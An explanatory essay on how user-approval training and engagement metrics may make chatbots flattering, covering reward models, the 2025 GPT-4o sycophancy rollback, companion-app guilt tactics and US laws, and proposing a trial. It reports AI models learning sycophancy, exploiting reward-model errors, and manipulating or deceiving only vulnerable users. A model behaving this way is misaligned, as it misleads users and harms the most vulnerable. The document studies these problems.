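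Loneliness and chatbot use may well reinforce each other. Moen (2026) summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article published by an app company. In the study, lonelier people turned to chatbots more, and people who used chatbots socially later became lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* also says loneliness can strengthen the pull of a human-like chatbot, but warns against assuming that human-like conversation is harmful in itself.

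In the trials by Ibrahim and Kirk, warmer chatbots did not affect people with weaker social lives noticeably more than other people. Lonely people may therefore seek out chatbots more often without being more sensitive to their warmth.

The compensatory account also implies that people should find it easier to give up a chatbot when their social lives improve. In Shen and colleagues' study, 13 entries called simply trying to cut down or quit helpful, and 15 called it unhelpful. All four people with the Pseudosocial Companion type who tried building real relationships said it helped, but none of the three with the Escapist Roleplay type who tried it said so. One of the four had deleted the app, contacted old friends and made new ones. Seven people are far too few to settle the matter, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to build relationships.

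## How user approval trains chatbots to praise

Loneliness may help explain who turns to a chatbot for comfort, but it doesn't explain why chatbots praise people so readily. Part of the reason seems to be the second loop, in which users' reactions shape the next version of the model. The woman's thumbs-up for the reply about her email could enter this loop as follows:

1. The model writes somewhat different replies to similar messages, and some of them contain compliments.
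2. Users give the replies they like a thumbs-up, choose them over alternatives, or come back the next day.
3. The developer uses these reactions for preference training. Developers call the model that predicts people's approval a reward model.
4. The developer tries candidate versions on small, randomly chosen groups of users (an A/B test) and compares the results.
5. Everyone gets the version that did best, and its replies collect the ratings for the next round.

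The loop can produce flattery even if users approve of compliments only slightly more often than of plain replies.

### How a slight preference grows

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each reply a score r and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

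Suppose people choose a reply with a compliment over an otherwise identical one 55% of the time. The compliment then adds only 0.2 points to a reply's score. But if the developer has the chatbot write four replies and keeps the one with the highest score, even this small advantage determines which is kept when the replies are otherwise equal. If 30% of replies originally contained a compliment, at least one of the four will contain one 76% of the time, so 76% of the kept replies will contain compliments. Real replies also differ in quality, so the effect would normally be smaller.

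*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines this process mathematically. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) For a small amount of training, the result in simplified form is

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})$$

Here p is the share of replies that agree with the user before training, η is the strength of the training, and the two averages are the mean scores of replies that agree and replies that don't. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies score higher on average, and less common if they score lower, as when graders penalise sycophancy.

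*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research on existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views.

### Ratings, comparisons and return visits

Commentators often treat thumbs-up ratings, paired preferences and return rates as one thing, "engagement" or "user approval". They reward different behaviour.

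| Signal | What the person does | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Reacts to a single reply | A pleasant or satisfying moment | The views of people who never react, and whether the advice was sound |
| Paired preference | Picks the better of two replies to the same message | Looking better than the alternative on a first reading | How the person would feel about such replies after a month |
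| Return rate | Comes back on a later day | Anything that brings people back, including usefulness, comfort and habit | Which replies brought them back, and whether they wanted to return |

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users left on about one reply in a thousand. The reward for hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million messages from real users.

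| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on the hearts users left on messages made the chatbot more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the chatbot also began to end conversations unprompted, because users tend to leave a heart on a friendly farewell. One version answered a string of gibberish by saying goodbye over and over, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The goodbyes and the drop in questions made the chatbot less likely to keep people talking.

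New users who gave more hearts were somewhat more likely to return. Those whose share of replies marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. But people who like a chatbot for any reason will probably both react to it and return to it, so this correlation does not show that the replies users mark with hearts make them return. The live test's results cover reactions but not return visits.

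An older experiment, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), directly measured return visits to Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers tried three reward models on separate groups of new users and compared them with a chatbot that had none.

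| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best result would raise that to about 13. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. People ask for a different reply when the first one disappoints them, so avoiding disappointment apparently mattered more for return visits than keeping the conversation going.

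Results from the app's star ratings support the same conclusion. Choosing replies that a reward model predicted would earn four stars, the top rating, made no clear difference to conversation length, but avoiding predicted one-star replies lengthened conversations by about 9%. Irvine and colleagues did not measure praise, and their chatbot was weak by today's standards, so many users may have stayed because they got fewer incoherent replies. The experiment shows that selecting replies can raise return rates, but not that warmth was responsible.

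Meta has since applied such methods on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim was to increase engagement. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch did so. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much their users interacted with them.

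Meta's team relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, and used thumbs-ups and continued conversations mostly to select training examples. In users' conversations, the reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had trained the chatbot to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and afterwards tried to keep the preference rate below 65%. Nie and colleagues list positive sentiment, preachiness and needless refusals among their main measures of replies, but not flattery.

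Rewarding chatbots for long conversations could encourage worse behaviour than flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot gave the user's ideas grand significance were also among the strongest predictors of a long conversation. These messages may not have caused the extra length, since people already absorbed in a conversation may invite them. But a reward model trained to predict conversation length would give them high scores in either case.

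### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of the whole loop is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

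Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the new version.

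*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), first published by The New York Times, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

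Users complained almost as soon as everyone had HH. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company's fuller account, published on 2 May, called the launch the wrong decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message (the model's standing instructions) that had unintended effects. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from those instructions rather than from users' ratings.

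The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG, the March version that OpenAI had restored. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Developers choose between whole versions of a model, so they may keep one that flatters people because it is better at something else.

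### Selection without intent

The episode shows that a company can choose a more flattering chatbot without intending to make one. OpenAI had published principles against sycophancy in its models, but the ratings and the A/B test favoured a sycophantic version, and the company had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against those results.

It is much weaker evidence that flattery brings people back. The test did not compare HH with an otherwise identical version that flattered less. HH differed from the older version in memory and other abilities as well as in tone, and any of these might have made people return. The employees' accounts also give no figures for the increase. In its own account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't say that return visits were the deciding factor.

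*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from users, many of whom said they believed sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep people using ChatGPT. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to".

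Wong's explanation is reasonable, since people do return to useful tools, but a return rate also counts people who come back for other reasons. The tone team had also told the company before the launch that the way HH held attention was a problem. The company ignored that warning, which doesn't mean it intended the result but does make the result less accidental.

Commercial pressure continued in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Such a goal doesn't require flattery, but it gives staff a reason to prefer whatever increases the number of daily users.

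A/B tests are also a fairly weak form of selection, because picking the best of eight candidates is one choice per update, whereas training can draw on millions of ratings. If flattery increases mainly during training, testing before release will detect it only after the model has learned it, and developers would do better to change what they reward.

### When only a few users reward flattery

Training can affect a minority of users in ways that averages don't show. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged it. The model had already received safety training and behaved well at first, but within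 a few rounds it learned to encourage the temptation.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and to advise everyone else properly. The result held in further tests where the notes did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

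Standard tests of sycophancy did not detect the change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the models' test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking task, for example, the chatbot stopped claiming that a failed booking had gone through and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip.

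The experiment used only simulated users, which rewarded bad advice because the researchers had told them to, so it can't show that commercial chatbots treat vulnerable people this way. But it does show that developers can't rule this out by looking at average ratings or average sycophancy. If one user in fifty rewards constant reassurance and the others dislike it, a capable enough model could learn to give it only to those who reward it.

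### Why flattery can be bad for business

Developers also have reasons to avoid flattery. HH did well among its test users and badly in public, which suggests that a short test can miss irritation that builds up with use or spreads as people compare examples. But the people who complained may have been unusual, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. People who suspect a chatbot of flattering them may stop believing its answers, as participants did in Lee's experiment. In Meta's test, the helpfulness score fell as the weight on Love reactions rose, and someone paying for help with code or contracts probably cares more about helpfulness.

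These reasons apply less to people who want company, such as those who missed GPT-4o when the less validating GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI has since let people choose ChatGPT's personality, which may satisfy both groups but also lets the people who most enjoy warmth ask for more of it.

OpenAI first responded to the failed update by promising to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users like at first but later find irritating. It would help less with compulsive use if the company measured satisfaction by return visits, because that measure can't distinguish people who keep trying and failing to quit from loyal customers.

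### What developers now promise and measure

In May 2025 OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. At that point the process did not include OpenAI's research on emotional reliance either.

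ChatGPT has since begun suggesting breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found GPT-5 much improved at handling simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

It is hard to check how OpenAI now weighs users' approval against other goals. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Later tests suggest flattery has not disappeared. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model rated conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 across 30 tasks as flattering and agreeable on average. The averages combine the two chatbots, so they do not show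 how much of the flattery came from the newer one.

Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022. Its 2026 figures on personal guidance go further than most because they come from real conversations and the company used the findings to train a less sycophantic model. But they measure how often Claude gives in to users or flatters them, not whether users come to rely on it.

### Laws on praise and unpredictable rewards

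Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a user. The techniques it lists include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", prompting users to return for emotional support, and discouraging them from taking breaks. The governor signed the bill on 24 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2225* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

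These rules apply only when the company knows the user is under 18 or when the chatbot is directed at minors. However, the definition of a companion chatbot is fairly broad and could include some general-purpose chatbots, since it covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection law, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that courts may award up to three times the actual damages.

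The law does not define "excessive", and even the two experienced teachers in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues agreed only moderately about which praise was excessive. The law also covers only praise "designed" to create attachment or prolong use. A company whose chatbot had learned to flatter from users' ratings could argue that nobody designed it to. A court might answer that choosing a model because people return to it counts as design, particularly if staff had warned that it flattered users.

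Earlier versions of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The clause was still in the bill when a California State Assembly committee analysed it, but it is not in the law enacted in October 2025 (text in CalMatters' *SB 243*, 2025). Trade organisations including TechNet opposed the bill while it contained the clause, but that does not establish why legislators removed it.

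For users known to be minors, California's law instead requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and guard against sexual content. The deleted clause on unpredictable rewards would have done little about steady praise. The part about encouraging more use came closer to addressing the second loop. Neither state's law mentions training on users' ratings or choosing a model by how often users return.

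## How the loop could be measured

Washington's law is based on the assumption that excessive praise can prolong use, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether praise makes people return to a chatbot when they are free not to. Researchers have mostly relied on questionnaires about how people feel, companies' records of how often they return, and saved conversations that show what the chatbot told them. They seldom have all three for the same person.

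### What questionnaires can test

Questionnaires work well for testing the premises about pleasure and loss of control, since only the user knows how a reply felt or whether they had meant to stop earlier. They are much less useful for testing whether kind replies bring people back, because people often don't know what prompts their habits.

Vasiliu counted at least seven scales for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. One of the best known, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, comes from a 2024 study of 1,040 Taiwanese adults. People with higher scores tended to use ChatGPT for longer and to be more depressed. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents another scale, for Chinese college students. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) adapts a third, the LLM-D12, which researchers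 had already translated into Arabic.

| Scale | Items | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, poor control, disrupted tasks and sleep, hiding one's use, relief from anxiety |
| AI Dependence Scale (AIDep-22) | 22 | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, loss of control |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impacts |
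| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Excessive trust, compulsive consultation, difficulty managing without a chatbot |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Dependence on help with tasks, dependence on the chatbot as a companion |

When researchers validate a scale, they usually check that its items form the groups they intended and that people answer related items consistently. The usual measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha. If all items count equally, it is

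$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between two items. The AIDep-22 reached 0.93 in the student survey reported in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*. That sounds almost perfect, but with 22 items it requires an average correlation of only about 0.38. A questionnaire about enthusiasm for cooking could do as well. A high alpha means that the items belong together, not that they measure an addiction. To establish that, researchers would have to compare scores with the judgments of clinicians who had interviewed the same people, and Vasiliu describes the evidence so far as lacking clinical correlates.

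Heavy but ordinary use can produce a high score because many items are about reliance. Suppose two people rate one item from each part of the AIDep-22 on a scale of 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first is a graduate student who gives most of her routine work to a chatbot and closes it at six. The second is the student who talks to an AI companion until three in the morning and has deleted the app five times.

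| Item | Graduate student | Student who can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI" | 2 | 5 |
| Delegates almost all academic tasks to AI because it does them faster and better | 5 | 1 |
| "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first" | 5 | 1 |
| Has tried to use AI less but never succeeded for long | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.00 |

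The graduate student scores higher, although only the other student has lost control. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting control and harm separately and requiring problems with both before classifying use as addictive. Some researchers already interpret their scores cautiously. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, and *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats its scores as degrees of reliance rather than evidence of addiction.

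Surveying the same people twice gives some idea of what comes first. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI. Those with stronger motives, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, later scored higher for problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties explained more of this link than how often people used it, even for practical motives.

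This would be expected if comfort were the reward, but the questions about motives and problematic use overlap. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, from which Suh and colleagues took most of their items, includes items about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. That is close to the definition of using it to manage feelings, so the two measures would probably be linked in any sample. (*Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a 2026 study of young adults, combined several such scales and removed overlapping items.) Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so some participants may already have had a problem when they first described their motives.

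### OpenAI's usage records

Usage records can show what people do without relying on their memories. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They used a language model to answer fixed questions about each one, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If any of these signs were detected, up to 20 narrower classifiers checked for particular behaviour by the user or the chatbot.

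The researchers focused on "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. These people triggered all the classifiers more often than randomly chosen voice users. But most of the roughly 6,000 power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional conversations were concentrated in roughly the top tenth, and a few people had them more than half the time.

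Phang and colleagues also followed power users for up to three months. The share of conversations with emotional content mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small group. That seems to count against a loop that draws people in further, but the researchers had selected people on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and people chosen at a peak tend to return to their usual behaviour whatever the chatbot does. To see a loop forming, they would need to follow new users from their first day.

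Heavy use was also a poor guide to how people regarded ChatGPT. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely than other voice users to consider it a friend, and most people in both groups did not.

Researchers could use records like these to test whether chatbots often give kind replies and whether people come back sooner after receiving them. SyPr could measure the praise, and the company already knows when each person returns. Phang and colleagues did not examine the second question, and a link between kind replies and earlier returns would be hard to interpret. If a woman has just written about her divorce, the divorce will probably lead both to a more sympathetic reply than usual and to an earlier return.

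### The four-week trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They gave participants ChatGPT accounts and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or topics of the person's choice). Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

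The assigned versions and topics made little difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. How long people chose to use the chatbot was a better predictor. Most used it for roughly the required 140 minutes over the month, but a few used it for far longer, and the heaviest users became more dependent and socialised less.

Heavier use might have caused the dependence, growing dependence might have caused the heavier use, or something else might have caused both. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone's dependence, but 20 out of 100 participants go through a breakup, which raises their dependence score by one point and makes them talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of five. The heaviest fifth of users will still show a one-point rise and everyone else none. Randomisation can't separate these explanations, because the researchers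 randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, not the amount of use.

Adjusting for time spent can also create differences that aren't real. In the trial's original analysis, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. But participants decided how long to talk after they knew which version they had. If the voice is more enjoyable, an ordinary person might use it for ten minutes a day, while only a lonely person would spend that long typing. Comparing people who spent ten minutes a day would then mean comparing ordinary voice users with lonely text users, and the voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect.

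The lack of clear differences between the assigned versions is only modest evidence against the reward account. With about 330 people using each version, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, slightly larger than the 0.19 that Ibrahim and colleagues found in their three-week trial. The study first measured dependence at the end of week one, so its analysis of changes would have missed any effect that appeared within days, as most of the sadness did in Kirk's trial. The versions also did not form a clear scale of warmth, since the classifiers found more emotional replies from the text version than from the "engaging" voice.

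### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Saved conversations contain a chatbot's exact replies in order, so researchers can check how often it praises people. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026), Jared Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. A language model labelled each message with up to 28 codes, such as romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot was conscious. On average, 65% of the chatbot's messages to each person affirmed or encouraged them.

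The researchers then asked which messages came before long stretches of conversation. For each code, they fitted the regression

$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 F + \varepsilon$$

where A is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if not, F is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. Because the outcome is a logarithm, raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of messages remaining after a coded message to those remaining after an uncoded one at the same relative position. For romantic interest this ratio was above 2, which is the doubling mentioned earlier.

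The regression can't even show that the romance came before the extra length. Suppose a romantic message comes halfway through a conversation of 400 messages, and an ordinary one comes halfway through a conversation of 200. The romantic message has twice as many messages after it as the ordinary one, but also twice as many before it. Because the regression holds relative position constant, β₁ mostly reflects the total length of the conversations in which a code appears.

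A better analysis would take all conversations that reached, say, 50 messages and compare how much longer they lasted depending on what the 50th message contained. It would also compare each person's conversations only with each other, since romantic users may talk for longer about everything.

The sample also limits the findings. Moore and colleagues selected people who had been harmed, recruiting many through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether chatbots affirm contented users just as often. Two people contributed 48% of the messages. The language model agreed well with human coders about whether the chatbot had expressed romantic interest (a kappa of 0.90), but much less well about whether it had affirmed the user (0.50) or given their ideas grand significance (0.24), which are the codes closest to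 praise. These figures rest on only 20 messages per code.

### Staying longer without enjoying it

A type of message can prolong conversations without being rewarding, as Julian De Freitas and two colleagues showed in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot replied in a way that might delay the user, such as by making them feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss or describing itself holding them back.

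In experiments with 3,300 American adults, when people said goodbye, chatbot replies meant to keep them from leaving increased their further engagement by up to 14 times. From their statistical analysis, the researchers attributed this to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. People stayed to find out what the chatbot had hinted at or to object to being held back. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

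Curiosity could be a kind of wanting, so some accounts based on reward could still fit these results. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people stayed because the chatbot was pleasant. They also suggest that a developer could make a conversation longer while making the user less likely to come back the next day, which is another reason to measure return visits rather than minutes or messages.

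### An experiment that could test the claim

Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving volunteers free access to a good general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks and leaving them to decide when to use it. They would pay everyone the same amount for completing questionnaires, whether or not they opened the chatbot, and send no notifications from it. Each person would randomly get one of eight versions, with every combination of praise, agreement and empathy. Asked about the woman's email to her manager, the versions would differ like this:

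| Ingredient | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Your opening sentence is well judged." | No compliment |
| Agreement | "Yes, ask for the week off now." | "You could ask now, or wait until the busy period ends." |
| Empathy | "It sounds as though asking makes you nervous." | No comment on her feelings |

All eight versions would give the same practical help, such as pointing out that the second paragraph repeats the first. The version without agreement would set out both options instead of telling her she was wrong. This avoids the comparison between support and condemnation that Cheng's experiments made. The chatbot could write its practical answer first and add the other ingredients in a second step, much as Isley and colleagues added warmth without changing the verdict. A steering vector would be harder for users to override, but the one in Kirk's trial changed humour, self-disclosure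 and sycophancy together.

Before the trial, independent raters would check that the versions were equally useful, and researchers could use SyPr to confirm that only the praise versions gave more praise. Reassurance would need a separate trial, run with clinicians, because its effect probably depends on how anxious people are and how often they ask for it.

In weeks 1 to 4, participants would use the chatbot as they liked. The main outcome would be whether someone who uses it on one day opens it again the next. Researchers would also record the time until each return and keep people who never come back in the analysis. Otherwise, a dull version that lost everyone except a few devoted users would seem to bring people back quickly.

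In weeks 5 and 6, half of the people whose chatbot had praised them, chosen at random, would stop receiving compliments. If praise had been bringing them back, the learning rule predicts that they would gradually return less often than those who still received it. Some might leave simply because the chatbot had changed, so another group should get an equally noticeable change unrelated to praise, such as a different layout. People for whom opening the chatbot had become automatic might keep using it for some time, as Turner's study of frequent posters on Twitter suggests.

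In weeks 7 and 8, on randomly chosen days, people would have to wait one or five minutes for the chatbot to open. The number who waited would measure wanting without relying on self-reports, and people could rate how much they enjoyed each session afterwards. If the praised group became more willing to wait while enjoying the sessions less, that would be much better evidence than sadness on a Friday of a split between wanting and liking.

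Someone with a deadline will also wait, so willingness to wait is not a sign of lost control. To test for lost control, participants could set themselves a weekly time limit that the app would let them override. Someone who regularly broke their limit, regretted it and lost sleep would come closer to the definition of behavioural addiction than someone who just used the chatbot a lot.

### How many people it would take

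Suppose 40% of people return the next day without praise and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 44%. The number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two return rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference of this size. With these numbers, the bracket is 0.2400 + 0.2464 = 0.4864 and the denominator is 0.04² = 0.0016, so n is about 2,400.

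| Return rate with praise | Rise from 40% | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 2 points | 9,500 |
| 44% | 4 points | 2,400 |
| 46% | 6 points | 1,060 |
| 50% | 10 points | 385 |

An experiment could test praise, agreement and empathy together without needing three times as many people, because every participant would count towards all three comparisons. With 4,800 participants, or 600 for each of the eight versions, 2,400 would get praise and 2,400 would not, and the same would be true of agreement and empathy. But detecting a 4-point difference between the effect of praise with empathy and its effect without empathy would take about four times as many people as detecting a 4-point effect of praise overall. Such differences are plausible, since a friendly style weakened some effects of agreement in Cheng's study.

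A trial of this size could still miss a serious effect on a minority. If praise raised the return rate from 40% to 90% in 3% of people and did nothing for the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 1.5 points. Detecting that would take nearly 17,000 people per group. The researchers should therefore also plan to compare the heaviest users of each version, and the number of people in each group who repeatedly broke their own limits. Those comparisons would be less precise but closer to what people mean by addiction.

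### What the results would mean

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Praise raises returns, and returns fall when it stops | Praise reinforces use, as the reward account predicts |
| Empathy raises returns but praise does not | Feeling understood is the reward, and flattery matters less than critics suppose |
| Agreement raises returns only until people learn that the chatbot agrees with everyone | People had valued it as a judge, not for the pleasure of approval |
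| None of the three raises returns | Usefulness, habit or circumstances explain most return visits |
| Returns rise, but people keep to their limits and suffer no harm | Kind replies create a habit, not an addiction |
| People wait longer, enjoy it less and break their limits more | Kind replies can lead to compulsive use |

Researchers could check the third result by telling a random half of the agreement group, near the end of the study, how often their chatbot sides with its users.

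Finding no difference would also be informative. With 2,400 people per group, the margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points, so the researchers could rule out any larger average effect on next-day returns. The reward account could then hold only if the effects were limited to a minority of users or took longer than a month to develop.

The trial would have limitations. Volunteers could get compliments from other chatbots, which would make the versions' effects seem more alike than they are. People who join a study of chatbots may also be more interested in them than most.

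### Safeguards

Developers already compare versions of their chatbots by how many people return, so the methods are familiar. The difficulty is that this trial would test whether something harms people by giving it to them. Phang and colleagues argue that companies should run experiments on emotional well-being only with users who know about the experiment and have opted in. Participants would need to know beforehand that the chatbot's manner could change during the study and might affect how attached they became, even if the researchers didn't tell them which version they had.

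Whichever version a participant is assigned, the chatbot should never support a delusion, withhold sympathy from a person in crisis or agree with a plan to hurt someone. Researchers should exclude people with current psychosis or severe compulsive reassurance seeking, and let everyone leave without losing their pay. Clinicians should contact anyone whose use rises sharply while their sleep or mood worsens, and an independent board should be able to end the trial early. At the end, participants should learn which version they had and get help if they find it hard to stop using the chatbot.

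Excluding vulnerable people would probably make praise look safer than it is, and contacting people early would prevent some of the harm that the trial is meant to measure. The researchers could address the second problem by counting each contact as an outcome. If clinicians had to contact 30 people in the praised group and 10 in the other, the difference would be evidence of harm even if nobody developed an addiction.
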